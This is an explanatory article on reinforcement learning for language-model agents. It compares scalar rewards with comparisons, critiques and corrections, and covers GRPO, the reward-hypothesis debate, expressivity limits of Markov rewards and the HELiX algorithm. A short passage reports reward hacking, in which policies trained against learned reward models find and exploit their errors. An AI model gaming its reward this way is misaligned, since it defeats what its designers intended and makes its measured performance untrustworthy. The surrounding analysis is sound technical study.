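# Training AI agents from language, comparisons, thumbs-up signals and corrections instead of a single reward number

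## How an agent learns from feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, something scores the result, and a training algorithm changes the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually a single number. AI companies train language models this way to make them follow people's wishes and to improve them at mathematics, programming and long tasks.

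People usually point out a mistake by choosing one draft over another, pressing a thumbs-down button, writing a comment or correcting the work themselves, rather than by giving a number. Each of these is a *feedback channel*, a form in which a judgement can reach the agent. Researchers have found ways to train agents on all of them, but the methods differ in how much of the original judgement they preserve.

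### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is called the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training the policy changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it.

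A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last action. For a mathematics question, it is the whole written solution. A *scalar reward* is a single number that scores a rollout, or one step of it.

Suppose an agent has to repair a database with corrupted records in five ordered steps: stop the service, save the current files, choose a backup, load it, and restart the service. Each step has ten options and only one is right, so there are 100,000 possible sequences. The agent gets every step right except the third, where it chooses the newest backup. That backup was made after the fault and contains the same bad records, so the repair fails. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses the general version of this problem, with any number of steps and options and a reward of 1 only if every step is right.

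### From a reward to an update

The reward has to change the weights somehow, and for language models the usual way is a *policy gradient*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, boils this family of methods down to one shape. For a whole rollout it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the token it chose at position $t$, given the text so far. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable. The *advantage*, $A$, is how much better the rollout did than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the rollout, a negative one lowers it, and the size of $A$ scales the change.

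The reward enters only as part of this multiplier. The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so a unit test, a human rater or another model can supply it. This is convenient, but $A$ is also the bottleneck, because whatever the judge noticed about the attempt can affect training only through it.

The baseline reduces noise. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, failures would contribute nothing and every success would make the sampled answer more likely, however easy the question. Subtracting the policy's average score leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and, as Lambert explains, makes individual updates vary much less.

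An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward still to come at each token. That network is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which removes this second network. Instead, the policy answers the same prompt many times, a reward function scores each answer, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for training reasoning models.

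Suppose the agent attempts the database repair 16 times and succeeds in 4. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the four successful attempts more likely and the twelve failures less likely. If all 16 had failed, every advantage would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the batch.

In the rollout that went wrong at step 3, all five steps get an advantage of −0.25, including the four right ones. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage whenever the reward comes only at the end. They call this a failure of credit assignment, the job of working out which actions caused the result. "Failure" is a little strong, because the right first step appears in every success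 and the bad backup in none. Over many rollouts, the errors tend to cancel out and the update points the right way on average, but this takes many attempts.

Averaging can still improve a model substantially. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, but the reasoning itself was not graded. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

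The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though researchers disagree about this step. If 1 attempt in 16 succeeds, the division raises that success's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87. If 8 succeed, it raises each success's advantage from 0.5 to 1. According to *Follow the Winners* (2026), this gives too much credit where the rollouts in a group are nearly indistinguishable, and a variant named Dr. GRPO leaves the division out for that reason. Lambert points out that without the division, a lone success in 16 tries counts for less, even though such a question may be the kind of hard case the model should learn from.

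GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has shifted by a set proportion within a batch. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a *reference model*, typically a frozen copy from before training. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for reasoning tasks switch this penalty off, but the measure of drift behind it is used widely in the field.

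### Copying examples, and measuring distance

That measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It compares two sets of probabilities over the same options, and the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, give it as:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and large when $P$ puts weight on options that are very unlikely under $Q$. Its value also depends on which distribution comes first. If $P$ gives two options 90% and 10% while $Q$ gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37 with $P$ first and 0.51 with $Q$ first (using natural logarithms).

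*Supervised fine-tuning* uses no scores. It trains on good answers from people or another model, raising the probability of each token in them. *DeepSeekMath* describes this in the same framework as reinforcement learning, with a multiplier that is always 1 and text that comes from a fixed set of examples instead of the policy's own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore show the agent the right backup, but it doesn't correct an error the agent made, because the agent makes no attempt of its own.

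*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. The student can imitate texts that the teacher wrote, which is supervised fine-tuning again, or it can match the teacher's full probabilities at each token. At step 3 a teacher might put 90% on one backup, 8% on the next oldest and almost nothing on the newest, and the student would get all of those probabilities from a single position in the text. KL divergence is the usual measure of the mismatch. With the teacher's probabilities first, the student is penalized mainly for missing things the teacher would write, while with the student's first (*reverse KL*), it is penalized mainly for writing things the teacher would not. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses the reverse form on text that the student wrote.

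### The same mistake on different channels

Here is what the agent with the wrong backup could receive.

| Channel | What reaches the learner | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 0 | Which step went wrong, and what to do instead |
| Preference comparison | "The other attempt was better." | Which difference mattered, and whether the other attempt even succeeded |
| Binary feedback | Thumbs down | Which step went wrong, and what the person objected to |
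| Critique | "Step 3 is wrong because that backup dates from after the fault." | Which of the other nine backups to use |
| Corrective example, one step | "Step 3: use the backup from 2 March." | Why that backup is the right one |
| Corrective example, full solution | All five right steps | Why each step is right |

Xu and colleagues study four similar forms of feedback: pass or fail, the position of the first wrong step, a correction of that step, and the full solution. They prove that learning from the richer forms can be exponentially faster than learning from the reward.

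The full solution is the best feedback for this one job, but it may not be for the next. Another database will have a fault on a different date, so an agent that has only learned to pick the 2 March backup will choose wrongly. The reason given in the critique, that the backup must be older than the fault, will still apply. Xu and colleagues' example can't show this advantage of a reason over an answer, because its one hidden sequence never changes.

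A second difficulty is that each kind of feedback enters training differently. The reward of 0 is used to compute the advantage. A thumbs down can be used the same way once someone decides whether it counts as 0 or −1. The full solution can be used for supervised fine-tuning. The critique doesn't fit either method directly, because it is neither a number nor text the agent should produce when it repairs a database. The agent can learn from it only through a score, a revised attempt, or a teacher model that receives the critique as input.

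*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), ranks training methods by how much of the feedback they lose in turning it into a training signal. The methods that lose the least keep the whole critique in the training text, next to the revised answer. Next are methods that use the feedback only to select which attempts to train on, followed by methods that reduce it to a score for each step, which keeps the location of the error but not the explanation. The methods that lose the most turn a comparison between two answers into a single number. Keeping more of the feedback is not always better, according to the survey. A model that trains on full critiques may learn to obey them even when they are wrong, while simple comparisons are cheap to collect in bulk from AI judges.

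### A scalar signal and a scalar goal

A single number can be the signal, meaning the form in which a judgement reaches the learner, or the goal, meaning what training tries to maximise. Complaints about "the single reward number" tend to conflate the two, but a method can use a single number for one and not the other.

With GRPO and a pass/fail check, the feedback and the signal that trains the policy are both single numbers. A *reward model* learns from human or AI judgements to output a scalar reward, so the feedback can take another form, such as comparisons, while the policy still trains on a single number. To make DeepSeek-R1 more helpful, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers, with another of its models as the judge. The judge compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. It used these comparisons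 to train a reward model that scores each answer, then used GRPO to train the policy to get higher scores.

Using several scores does not change the goal either, if the designers add them together. DeepSeek's total reward summed terms for reasoning, general quality and sticking to one language. The language term made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read. By adding the terms together, the designers settled this trade-off between task performance and readability before training started.

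*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost anything a person does to a robot as a choice among options, in which the person is more likely to choose options that score higher on a single hidden reward function. If someone replaces the newest backup with the one from 2 March, the learner infers that the corrected sequence has more reward than the sequences other possible corrections would have produced. If someone hits the off switch at step 3, it infers that stopping there has more reward than carrying on. An instruction such as "use a backup older than the fault" stands for all the sequences that comply with it, and the learner infers that these have more reward, on average, than the sequences that other instructions would have picked out. Words, corrections and comparisons all become evidence about a function that assigns one number to each rollout,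 so the reason given in a critique matters only to the extent that it changes the ranking of rollouts.

Xu and colleagues' agent receives only text and never sees a reward, but they judge it by how much hidden reward it misses.

Distillation departs most clearly from a single reward number because it trains the agent to match a teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, without ranking rollouts by quality. Training code still reduces the mismatch to one number, the loss, as nearly all machine learning does. But the loss measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the teacher's, not whether the agent completed a task such as repairing a database.

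If an agent learns slowly because a 0 could mean a hundred different errors, a richer signal is the obvious remedy. *Reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, is a different problem, and a richer signal may not fix it. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with them in large-scale training. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that pass/fail checks work well for mathematics and code but do not extend to open-ended tasks, and that replacing them with a learned scalar reward brings the hacking back. In DeepSeek's case, the reward that failed was one a model had estimated from comparisons, and it failed once the policy had trained against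 it for long enough to find its errors. This is not evidence against scalar goals in general, because a pass/fail check is also a single number.

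## What a single reward number cannot express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions. If the hypothesis is false, some goals cannot be expressed as a single reward number. If it is true, richer feedback can only help people find a suitable reward or help agents learn from it faster.

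### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a related but separate claim. It hypothesises that an agent maximising reward in a rich environment would develop perception, language, social skills and the other abilities that make up intelligence. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them all together because winning requires all of them. Silver and colleagues expect even a reward for collecting round pebbles to produce a wide range of abilities, since a good enough collector would have to understand tides, build tools and persuade people to help.

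Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most agents have several conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum of them misses some good compromises. Suppose the database-repair agent gets up to 10 points for speed and up to 10 for preserving data. A hasty policy scores 10 and 0, a slow one 0 and 10, and a balanced one 4 and 4. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on data, the hasty policy gets $10w$ and the slow one $10(1-w)$, so one of them always gets at least 5, while the balanced policy always gets 4. Someone who wants every repair to be tolerable in both speed and data preservation would choose the balanced policy, but no choice of weights ranks it first.

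Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, where no gain in speed makes up for lost data, and to priorities that change. If the weights change, an agent that has seen both scores can adapt almost at once, but one that has seen only the sum lacks the information it needs to adapt. Vamplew and colleagues read the pebble example as a warning. It resembles the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

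The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that their hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing one goal, whereas the reward hypothesis concerns whether rewards can represent every goal. AlphaZero is good evidence for the claim about abilities, but it hardly bears on the reward hypothesis, because winning at Go is easy to score. The problem with weighted sums does bear on the reward hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out other ways of combining scores into one number. For example, if the reward for each repair is the *lower* of its two scores, the hasty and slow policies get 0 and the balanced one gets 4.

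### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Most of the theory concerns *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It matters only as part of the whole set of rewards, which expresses preferences, so the question is which preferences such a set can express.

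Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three ways to specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all earn more than every other policy;
- an ordering of policies, for instance into great, good and unacceptable ones;
- an ordering of rollouts of a fixed length, which can capture a task such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

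"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that each kind of task it studies includes some that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. A case with only two states shows why a Markov reward can't express this task.

Suppose an agent has to write two words, "colour" and then "centre". It can spell each the British way (1) or the American way (2), and either is fine if it is consistent. The state records only which word comes next, so the agent's choice for the first word has no effect on the state it meets second. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards at the two words, and let $V_{12}$ be the total for a policy that spells the first word the British way and the second the American way. Then:

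$$V_{11} + V_{22} = r_1(1) + r_2(1) + r_1(2) + r_2(2) = V_{12} + V_{21}$$

If both consistent policies earned more than both inconsistent ones, the left side would be larger. The two sides are always equal, so no such reward exists. The same argument works if the agent passes through the states many times, or if later rewards count for less, provided its actions don't affect which state comes next. Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state.

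To estimate how often a task has no suitable reward, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies are a poor guide to the tasks people actually want. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, given a full description of the environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

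### The exact conditions

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences are between lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories, and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk.

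| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | One that leaves justice and mercy unranked |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | One whose preferences run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportions, never changes which is better | "Finish as many jobs as possible, with at most five errors a day on average" |
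| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B | "Never risk a data leak, whatever the benefit" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | "Spell the second word to match the first" |

The error limit breaks independence. Suppose a careful policy finishes 60 jobs a day with 4 errors, and a fast one finishes 90 with 8. The careful policy is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose each policy splits the days equally with a slow one that finishes 50 jobs with no errors. The careful mix averages 55 jobs and 2 errors a day, and the fast mix averages 70 jobs and 4 errors. Both mixes are within the limit, so the fast mix is better.

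Bowling and colleagues state the temporal axiom in terms of lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of the value $u$ that the other four axioms guarantee:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means $A$ preceded by the step $t$. Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, an earlier step can shrink a preference but not reverse it. Consistent spelling requires the preference to reverse, because "centre" is better than "center" after "colour" but worse after "color".

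Only this last axiom depends on the reward being Markov. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four are enough. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues note, however, that computing this reward can require remembering everything that has happened.

### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

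In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply this kind of analysis to three types of task that people might want. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a Markov reward always exists.

It has been proved that, with several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking amounts to a fixed weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this rules out strict priorities, maximising the worst score, and reaching a minimum on one score before improving another. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the difficulty comes from goals in the form of minimum requirements, not from having many objectives in itself, since even weights that vary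 with context can become part of the state.

Skalse and Abate's second type of task involves risk. A cautious person may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, which values the certain 5 at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, no new Markov reward can apply such a curve to the totals of an old one. It can only rescale or shift them, because whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward does not take that into account. The proof assumes that each step's reward counts for at least half as much as the one before.

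*Modal* tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. For the database agent, a similar instruction might be "never do anything you can't undo". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. But an action that is reversible on one server may be permanent on another, so no single reward works everywhere. Listing these states also requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

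*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, presents these results as a disproof. This goes too far for some of the tasks, because Sutton's wording doesn't say that the reward must be Markov. A reward equal to the square root of the whole rollout's total can express the cautious gambler's preference. But the limit on average errors violates independence, so no reward can express it, even one that depends on the whole history. This refutes Sutton if such a limit counts as a goal, as most managers would probably say it does, rather than as a badly stated preference.

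### What several numbers restore

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent several rewards at each step and counts a policy as acceptable if the expected total of each reward reaches a set minimum. With enough rewards, this rule can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states with the same frequency as an acceptable one.

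Requiring consistent spelling, whether British or American, takes two rewards. The first gives +1 for "colour", −1 for "centre" and 0 for either American spelling. The second is the same with the signs reversed. A policy passes if it totals at least 0 on both. The all-British and all-American policies total 0 on each reward and pass. A policy that mixes British and American spellings gets −1 on one of the rewards and fails.

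The restriction to deterministic policies matters for language models, which pick tokens at random. A policy that chooses each word by a separate coin toss also averages 0 on both rewards, so it passes even though half of its texts are inconsistent. Extra rewards also make training harder. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective and argues that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

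### How much this matters in practice

A language model's state is all the text so far, so a Markov reward on the last token can depend on the whole rollout, and "1 if the spellings match, otherwise 0" is a valid reward. Letting the reward depend on the whole rollout solves the spelling and risk problems. It doesn't help with limits on averages across many rollouts, or with facts that the text leaves out, such as whether someone could still undo a repair.

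Designers mostly face the more ordinary problem of choosing the number. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents on a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents, with both scores between 0 and 1. With this weight, a perfect answer always beats a worthless one, but a better answer doesn't always beat a worse one. For example, an answer worth 0.5 with full search progress gets 0.75 and beats an answer worth 0.7 with no progress. How much search progress is worth can't be derived mathematically. Before training on the combined reward, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved rollouts to see how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two attempts. They described 0.25 as a common trade-off.

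People find such judgements hard. Abel and colleagues cite the computer scientist Michael Littman and co-authors, who observe that it is hard to put a number on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. They also cite a finding that the rewards people give tend to depend on the agent's whole policy and not just its current state. Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that even if a squirrel does maximise a single reward called "survival", knowing this doesn't help anyone write down a reward that would produce a squirrel. For language models, the difficulty of choosing a suitable reward seems to cause failures much more often than the limits proved by the impossibility results. Richer feedback can help even when it is still turned into a single number, because it is often easier to say which of two repairs is better than to score either one.

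### Which kinds of feedback escape the limit

Silver and colleagues count thumbs-up clicks, and even remarks in ordinary language, as possible sources of reward. The limits of a single number apply to any feedback that training turns into a score, including comparisons and critiques. A reward model trained on comparisons ranks outputs in a consistent order, so it cannot represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Written criteria can keep several objectives separate if each has its own minimum score, but not if the designer adds the scores together.

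Suppose a publisher wants half its texts in British spelling and half in American, each consistent throughout. If both kinds of text earn the same reward, a policy that writes only British texts does as well as one that writes half of each. If one kind earns more, the best policy writes only that kind. So no reward for individual texts can single out the even split, unless training also includes something like a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation avoid this limit because neither gives the agent a total to maximise. If an agent learns to match a set of examples with equal numbers of each kind, it will learn the split along with the spelling.

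## How little one number tells the learner

A reward can express a goal perfectly and still be slow to learn from. In the five-step database repair, the pass/fail check gives 1 to the sequence that works and 0 to the other 99,999. The database's owner would rank them the same way, but an agent that starts by guessing will almost always get 0.

### Counting the bits

Information theory measures how much a message teaches in *bits*. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and less likely outcomes carry more. Suppose a question has a single right answer, which the policy gives with probability $p$, its pass rate. Seeing the right answer is then worth $-\log_2 p$ bits. A pass/fail label on the policy's own attempt is worth, on average, at most:

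$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 0.5, the right answer and the pass/fail label each provide 1 bit. At 0.001, the right answer provides about 10 bits and the label about 0.011, because the learner can expect a fail almost every time. For an agent that picks its repair steps at random, the right answer provides 16.6 bits and the label 0.00018.

Anyone who has seen the only right answer can check a guess against it, so the label adds nothing. Above 0.5, the formulas still give more bits for the label than for the answer. At 0.9, for example, they give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the label. The comparison is misleading because the formula for the answer measures the surprise of one particular answer, while the formula for the label averages over outcomes.

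Long rollouts widen the gap. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that supervised fine-tuning offers something to learn at every token, while a policy gradient gets on the order of one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. For rollouts of thousands of tokens, that is roughly 1,000 times less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. It estimates that pre-training offers about 3 bits per token for most of the training run. A reasoning task of 10,000 tokens with a pass/fail reward offers less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's task of a million tokens offers less than a millionth of a bit per token. All these figures are upper limits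 on what a model learns.

If reinforcement learning delivers so little information, a small number of parameters should be able to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Training the smallest add-on they tried, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. This result is consistent with the low estimate of information but doesn't prove it, since the model may have needed only a small change regardless of the feedback.

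### When every attempt gets the same reward

GRPO learns even less than these ceilings allow. In principle a failed attempt teaches a little, namely not to try that again. But GRPO gets no update from a group in which all $N$ attempts earn the same reward. For independent attempts, the probability of such a group is:

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

With a pass rate of 0.01 and groups of eight, it comes to about 92%.

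| Pass rate | Most that one label can teach, on average | Chance that a group of eight gives no update | Average attempts until there is both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 99% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 92% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 43% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.8% | 3 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) call these groups silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no update, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7%.

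Those figures describe a fixed model, but the waste is similar in real training. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using groups of eight rollouts. Averaged over training, 46% and 53% of the groups on mathematics problems, respectively, contained both passes and fails. On logic puzzles, the shares were 37% and 43%. The other groups, roughly half or more of the rollouts, contributed nothing to the policy gradient.

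Even when a group is mixed, the size of the update depends on how evenly it splits. Bay and Yearick prove that for $k$ successes in $N$ attempts, the GRPO update is the difference between the average gradients of the successes and the failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}$$

For 16 attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 if half succeed and about half that, 0.24, if only one does. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multipliers would be 0.25 and 0.06, so the second would be about a quarter of the first.

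The usual remedy is to discard groups whose attempts all pass or all fail. *DAPO* (2025) describes *dynamic sampling*, in which the trainer keeps drawing prompts and discarding such groups until the batch is full. This reached the same performance faster in its experiment. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that reports of such gains usually count only training steps and omit the discarded sampling, which can multiply the work several times over. It also derives the average number of attempts needed to see both a pass and a fail, $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which gives the last column of the table.

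Another remedy is to choose better prompts in advance. Ellison and colleagues first trained a model briefly on 512 prompts, then compared its pass rate on every prompt before and after. In the main run they favoured prompts that the model had gone from nearly always failing to sometimes solving. For the smaller model, this raised the share of mixed groups on mathematics from 46% to 61%, though average test accuracy rose only from 37.7% to 39.5%. The preparation added rollouts equal to about 15% of the main run. Neither remedy helps with a question the agent never solves, but a single comment on a failed attempt might.

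### Which action deserves the credit

When some attempts in a group succeed and others fail, the rewards show which ones worked but not why. This is a bigger problem for agents that use tools than for short mathematics solutions. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical rollout as a series of turns. In each turn, the model thinks, takes an action such as calling a tool, and reads the result. After the final answer, a single 0 or 1 scores the whole rollout. Such rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026).

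Averaging over many rollouts eventually shows which choices deserve credit, but the number of rollouts needed rises steeply as the effect of each choice shrinks. Suppose a good choice at one turn raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. It takes about 200 rollouts with that choice and 200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from luck. If the choice raises the chance only to 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each. In a long task, many useful choices probably have effects this small.

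Some methods try to assign credit more finely by comparing individual steps across rollouts. According to *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), credit for whole rollouts is coarse, while credit for single steps is more precise but noisier. The paper's method mixes the two at each step, with a balance that depends on the probability the model assigned to its own response. It had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on the ALFWorld and WebShop benchmarks. Methods like this make better use of the final rewards, but they add no new judgement about what went wrong.

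### A theory of learning from words

A critique can supply that judgement, and Xu and colleagues work out how much it can speed up learning. In their model, the agent acts, reads a text response, and acts again, but never sees the reward.

The agent reasons about *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback on it. In the database example there is one hypothesis for each of the 100,000 sequences, namely that this sequence is the right one. The theory makes three assumptions:

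- Given any hypothesis, the agent can work out how good each action would be.
- The agent has a *verifier*, which scores how badly a hypothesis clashes with the feedback on an action. Like a unit test, it can show that a hypothesis is wrong but not that it is right. For example, the comment "step 3 is the first mistake" clashes with every hypothesis in which the agent's third step was correct.
- The feedback is *unbiased*, which means that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Individual comments may still be wrong.

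Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its *transfer eluder dimension*. Roughly, the agent can still learn from an action if two hypotheses both fit the feedback so far but predict different rewards for that action. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which the agent can still learn from each one. If it is small, the agent needs only a few comments to work out the reward of every action.

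The table gives the dimension under four kinds of feedback for a task with $L$ steps and $S$ options at each step. $O(\cdot)$ means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor". The last two columns apply to the database repair, where $L$ is 5 and $S$ is 10. They assume the agent starts with a random guess and never retries a sequence it has ruled out.

| Feedback on each attempt | Transfer eluder dimension | Bits from the first attempt, on average | Attempts needed at worst |
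|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | $O(S^L)$ | 0.00018 | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $O(SL)$ | 0.52 | 46 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $O(L)$ | 3.7 | 6 |
| The full solution | $O(1)$ | 16.6 | 2 |

With only the position of the first error, the agent may try nine wrong options at each of the five steps, failing 45 times before it succeeds. With corrections, it fails at most once per step. Most of the reduction in failures comes from knowing where the error is. The position carries only half a bit of information on the first attempt, since a random guess usually fails at step 1, but that is nearly 3,000 times as much as pass or fail. Knowing the position also lets the agent solve one step at a time instead of searching for the whole sequence at once.

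GRPO would do worse than the 100,000 in the first row. It keeps no record of failed sequences, so a randomly guessing policy would need 100,000 attempts on average to reach its first success, and there is no upper limit on how many it could need. That success would only make the right sequence somewhat more likely.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from feedback is never harder than learning from the reward, as long as the verifier can use the feedback to tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. A preference comparison may not meet this condition, because the better of two repairs can still fail.

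### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX to show that an agent can exploit such feedback. After each comment, HELiX discards the hypotheses that fit the feedback clearly worse than the best one. If some action is the best choice under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and acts on it. The agent then either gets that reward or receives feedback that helps rule the hypothesis out.

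The performance guarantee concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent misses compared with always taking the best action. Over $T$ attempts, the regret is at most:

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{3/4}\,(\log M)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension, $M$ is roughly the number of hypotheses the verifier can tell apart, and the tilde means the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero, but the bound on that average falls tenfold only with 10,000 times as many attempts. If the verifier's score is a squared error, $T^{3/4}$ improves to $\sqrt{T}$, and 100 times as many attempts are enough.

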